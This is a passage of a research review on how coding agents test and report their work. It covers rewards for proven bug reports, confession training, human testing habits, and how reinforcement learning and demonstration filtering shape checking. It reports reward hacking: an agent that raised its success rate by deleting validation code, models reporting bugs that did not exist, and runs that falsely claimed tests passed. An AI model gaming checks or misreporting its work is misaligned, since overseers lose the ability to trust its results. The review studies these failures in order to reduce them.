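*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward that avoids this by rewarding bug reports only when they come with proof. A model reads a Python function and answers that it is correct or buggy. "Correct" always earns b, whether or not it is true. "Buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. If a fraction p of the inputs the model proposes for a faulty function make it fail, looking for a bug in that function earns p·r on average. The model should therefore keep looking only if p·r is greater than b.

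Two small code models behaved roughly as predicted. With p·r/b at 0.95, both nearly stopped reporting bugs, and at 2, both kept reporting them. At 3, the reward for reporting bugs was so large that both reported bugs that did not exist. The share of correct programs that they judged correct fell from 80% before training to 45% for one model, and from 74% to 52% for the other. Each model had only one run at each of these settings, and the models reasoned about the code without running it.

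Verifying the evidence led to more valid proofs in a companion experiment with logic puzzles. Some runs rewarded an honest verdict only if its proof was valid. Others gave the reward at random, at a rate that matched the starting model's success. In two pairs of runs where honest verdicts stayed common, the share of valid proofs rose from 77% to 86 or 87% when the reward depended on validity, and stayed at 77% when it did not. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding candour can improve checking as well as reporting, at least in small models, if something verifies the evidence behind the report.

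Training honesty separately does not tie the reward to the strength of the agent's evidence. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on confessions, in which a model gives its main answer and then a separate account of how it behaved. The honesty reward for the confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. This removes the penalty for admitting a skipped test, but an agent that runs one weak test and says so can get the same honesty reward as one that tests thoroughly. A confession also can't reveal a defect the agent never found.

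*Split Personality Training* puts an honest persona in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the persona can't change how the main model checks that work. OpenAI's method trains the same weights that do the task, so it could make checking better or worse. Either kind of report could still help indirectly. For example, if an agent reports that it tested only anonymous functions, the harness can send it back to test named ones.

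Prompts can ask an agent to report its work honestly or to check it. *PhysCodeGym* ran the same DeepSeek model in Claude Code, whose instructions stressed faithful reports of failed tests and skipped steps, and in Codex, whose instructions stressed running tests. In two tasks chosen for close reading, the agent in Codex ran a simulation and inspected the output after its successful revisions. The paper suggests this behavior may be linked to the instructions, but two tasks are too few to establish that.

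Neutral prompt wording avoids adding pressure, but OverclaimBench's prompts were already neutral. General warnings about misleading suggestions had mixed results in *XYEval*. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a warning eliminated losses on Terminal-Bench but reduced them only from 10.5% to 9.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

A rule about evidence worked better against false accusations. Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check independently, and the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2% across two models and four harnesses. A similar rule for completion claims could require a test result for each requirement, but an agent could satisfy it with a test that cannot fail.

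## Did agents learn shallow checking from human code?

An agent may test narrowly because its early training data contained little thorough testing. Developers first train a language model to predict text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. The collection holds a lot of finished code, but fewer of the failed test runs and discarded attempts that came before it. A model that imitates this material well would write plausible code and stop without testing it thoroughly. Reinforcement learning could correct this only if the model still sometimes checked its code thoroughly.

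Even a useful habit spreads slowly if it starts out rare. Treat thorough checking as a yes-or-no choice that the model makes with probability p, and suppose it raises the chance of passing by Δ. The average push that training gives this choice is then roughly proportional to

p · (1 − p) · Δ

The push is about 25 times weaker when 1% of rollouts include a thorough check than when 50% do. At 1%, a group of eight rollouts also has only an 8% chance of including at least one thorough check, compared with 57% at 10%.

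A model can learn habits from public code and its tests, from debugging records such as bug reports and forum answers, and from demonstrations, which are recorded attempts at coding tasks that developers use for fine-tuning. People wrote most of the code and debugging records, but other models usually produce the demonstrations, so a bad habit in a demonstration may come from another model's training rather than from people.

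### How developers test

*Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) recorded how 2,443 programmers worked in four popular code editors, for a total of about 161 working years. Only 43% of their 3,508 projects showed any sign that someone had read, changed or run a test. In projects with tests that the editor could run, developers ran at least one in 8% of 59,198 sessions. When they did test, they averaged 15 runs per session, but 86% of all runs contained a single test case.

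The developers also overestimated how much they tested. They guessed that testing took 49% of their time on a project, but the recordings showed 28%. Developers on 574 projects claimed to write their tests before their code, but the recordings showed this on only 47.

These figures exclude manual testing and tests run on the command line or a build server. Most participants also had less than three years' experience. Among 181 heavier users, who were more experienced, 58% of projects showed some testing.

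A model trained on public projects learns from what programmers publish, not from what happens in their editors. In the editors, 57% of test runs failed, but Beller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that failing tests broke only 4% of Java builds on Travis CI, a service that builds and tests projects automatically. Most of the tests the model learns from would therefore already pass.

Agents nearly always run some check, whereas people ran tests in 8% of sessions, so agents have clearly not copied how often people test. The comparison is rough because a session may end before there is anything to test, but the gap is so large that later training or the harness's instructions must have added checking. Human habits are more likely to explain what agents test than whether they test.

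Agents' habit of suspecting the test when it fails may also come from humans. When a test failed, developers first read the test's code in about half of cases and the code under test in about a fifth. But reading the test is a sensible way to find out whether the test or the code is wrong, and agents that dismiss a failure often skip it.

### Do agents' tests look like human ones?

Agents do share one habit with human programmers. Both print values to see what a program is doing. *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (Beller, Spruit and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 176 developers and found that 71.6% used print statements for debugging. It also recorded 458 developers, who didn't use the editor's debugger in 91% of sessions.

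Chen and colleagues found that agents wrote more prints than assertions in their test files with all five models compared, at 3.0 to 6.4 prints per assertion. The models came from five different companies, and one would expect such similar behaviour if they had learned it from similar material.

That material is more likely to be debugging scripts than published test suites, because test suites need assertions to report failures. Training could also favour print statements without any imitation of human code, because an agent reads the output of every command it runs and so gets information directly from a print statement.

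In the same study, the rate at which agents wrote test files ranged from 2.4% to 98.6% across models on the same issues, which counts against shared human habits as the explanation. But the companies don't disclose their training data, so some models may have learned from demonstrations with many more tests. GPT-5.2, which had the lowest rate, wrote test files when the prompt required them, so it evidently could write them but usually didn't. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research with a similar conclusion, that models trained to reason at length mainly learn when to use behaviours they already have.

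How often a model reproduces the reported failure before editing the code varies just as much between two open models from the Qwen family. The model that *LEGO-RL* started from did so in 6.7% of its rollouts, while the one that Mohsin and colleagues started from did so in 94.4% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. The two studies used different harnesses and may have counted differently, but human code alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

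### Does a model need the habit before reinforcement learning?

In the best-known test of this idea, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) trained two small pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

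Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failing approaches much more often than Llama. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely backtracked.

Two models can differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tried giving Llama the missing habits by fine-tuning it on a small set of solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed checking, backtracking and two other habits. Llama then matched or beat Qwen after reinforcement learning. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left its score at about 30 to 35%, so the benefit did not come from longer answers alone. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

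Reinforcement learning then made checking and backtracking more common, and made it rarer to split a puzzle into subgoals or work backwards from the target.

Gandhi and colleagues also changed the text the model learned from before reinforcement learning. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the pages showed the four habits, and found that checking and backtracking were uncommon even in these pages. They had a model rewrite both groups of pages in the same format, then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen only if it had been trained on the pages that showed the habits. In this setting, training on text with too little checking limited what rewarding final results could achieve.

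The result may not carry over to coding, which Gandhi and colleagues left to future work. A Countdown player can check an answer with a line of arithmetic, while a coding agent has to work out which test would expose a defect. Counting visible checks is also unreliable, because late in training Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried combinations until one worked.

Later research on mathematics supports part of this account. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait", which models often write before reconsidering a step. In 17 of 18 cases where reinforcement learning was applied directly to pretrained models that hardly used the word, it stayed almost absent. But 13 of 14 such models picked it up from fine-tuning on recorded reasoning.

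Released intermediate versions of OLMo-3 show that its use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens during mid-training. Mid-training is a later stage of training on text, which for OLMo-3 included records of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies habits a model picked up earlier in training.

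But accuracy in the 18 cases rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and similar phrases such as "let me check" did not replace "wait". A model can therefore improve greatly without the visible habit, so the habit probably isn't necessary. The word is also an imperfect sign of checking. In a test with planted arithmetic errors, reinforcement learning made such words a better signal of an error in OLMo-3's output, but the model also used them more readily when there was no error.

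Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create new behaviour. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that every reasoning path in models trained this way already exists in the pretrained models they started from. *Echo Chamber* (2025), based on models pretrained from scratch for the study, also concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour from pretraining.

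By contrast, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that training raised the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts by 10 to 30 percentage points, more than it would if it only reordered the answers the model already gave. *SRPO* (2025) reports that the model did little checking early in training and much more later, sometimes by writing code to verify a mathematical answer.

The disagreement matters less for coding agents than it may seem. A model that performs a kind of check once in a million attempts is capable of it, but a training run of 14,000 rollouts will almost certainly never reward that check.

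### Checking before and after reinforcement learning on code

Mohsin and colleagues provide the closest coding parallel to the priming experiment. They applied the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct patches and good tests, to two versions of a model, one of which had first been trained on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raised the share of issues solved by 7.8 percentage points in that version and by 4.0 in the other. The demonstrations also taught the agent to search more widely for the fault, so better checking may account for only part of the difference.

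The changes in *LEGO-RL* fit the argument about rare habits. Rereading an edited file was already common (73.6% of rollouts) and became nearly universal, while reproducing the failure before editing stayed rare. By the formula above, training would at first have reinforced the rarer habit about a third as strongly, even if both habits were equally useful. They may not have been, in which case rarity explains less of the difference.

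*CodeMidas* also found more varied checking after training. These increases are evidence against human habits setting a firm limit, but they don't show where the agents' original habits came from. LEGO-RL's starting model already solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, so it had moved well beyond imitating public code.

Reinforcement learning can also produce faults that have little to do with imitation. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), a trained agent used 71% of its tool calls to build and validate the code, and learned to rerun builds when the infrastructure was unreliable. Longer training raised its success rate to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code. This is cheating rather than perfunctory checking, and a weakness in the reward explains it much more simply than human habit does.

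### How developers choose demonstration runs

A common way to make demonstrations is to have a strong model attempt many tasks and keep the runs that pass. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks. They kept the 6,457 that passed and trimmed these to 5,016 so that no task appeared too often. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these runs solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 33.4 percentage points.

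This filter finds correct patches well but does little to select for careful checking. In the earlier example, thorough checking raised the pass rate from 70% to 74.6%. If half of all attempts include a thorough check, about 51.6% of the passing ones will. The filter also discards careful runs that failed, although the wrong solutions in the Countdown experiment suggest that models can still learn useful habits from such runs.

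*AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", a category that covers missing verification, blind retries, and edits that undid earlier progress. Runs without checks therefore make up only part of the 10.7%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% between models, so an agent trained to imitate passing runs would see far more Lucky Passes from some models than from others.

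Some selection rules also favour short runs. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) chooses the shortest run that meets a minimum standard and then requires its patch to pass. Mohsin and colleagues gave runs with fewer steps up to 1.5 times as much weight. Extra tests make a run longer, so such rules can teach an agent to skip them unless the standard requires them. The standard in *From Patches to Trajectories* credits finding out how the program behaves when it runs, which should protect some checks.

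A model may learn to skip thorough checks even from a balanced set of examples. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained small models on equal numbers of full and empty checks. The models usually learned to produce the empty ones, which were easier to imitate. Reinforcement learning made full checks frequent when sampling was set to produce more varied answers, but not at the standard setting. Too little variety could also keep thorough checks rare in coding agents.

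### Better examples of checking

Demonstrations can improve checking directly. In the *ExecCritic* experiments, imitating a stronger model made valid tests much more common before any reinforcement learning. Mohsin and colleagues included demonstrations of tests that distinguish faulty code from fixed code, and pairs of right and wrong patches at the same location. They then looked at issues for which at least one of the agent's eight patches was correct. The agent chose a correct patch for 72% of these before training, 75% after demonstrations and 83% after reinforcement learning that rewarded good tests. (Each figure comes from that version's own patches, so the choices weren't equally difficult.)

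Filtering demonstrations by how the agent worked also shows promise. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared training on 5,000 randomly chosen successful runs with training on 5,000 runs that scored highly for their process. Models of three sizes did better with the high-scoring runs, by 10, 16 and 19 points on a measure that allows three attempts per task. The tasks covered general tool use, not only coding, and the process score covered more than checking.

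*Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) ranked 155,144 successful coding runs by their structure, and models trained on the top-ranked runs solved more of SWE-bench Verified than models trained on random ones. But the ranking counts repeated file inspection and late editing as signs of inefficiency, so a run might rank lower because the agent reread its work or reproduced a bug before changing anything.

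A filter aimed at checking would need more specific rules. In one group of coding demonstrations, *ZGCM-1* (2026) rejects any that claim a test passed when the agent never ran it. This removes false reports but would still admit a run with one weak test and an honest report. Developers could also run each demonstration's tests on the original faulty code and keep only runs with a test that fails. This rule has the advantage of not needing a model judge. Kou and colleagues found that automated judges could reverse the trends that human labels showed in how often models revised their reasoning.

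Another remedy is to include more records of testing and review in a model's training text before reinforcement learning. These could be logs of failed builds with the edits that fixed them, or review comments that point out an untested case. The Countdown experiment suggests that a few million tokens can help a small model on a narrow task, but the measured benefit was in solving puzzles, not in testing software.

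Good examples may not be enough if later training works against them. Kou and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach a model to write "wait", but their reinforcement learning then removed the word. Thorough testing learned from demonstrations could fade in the same way if the grader misses the defects those tests expose.
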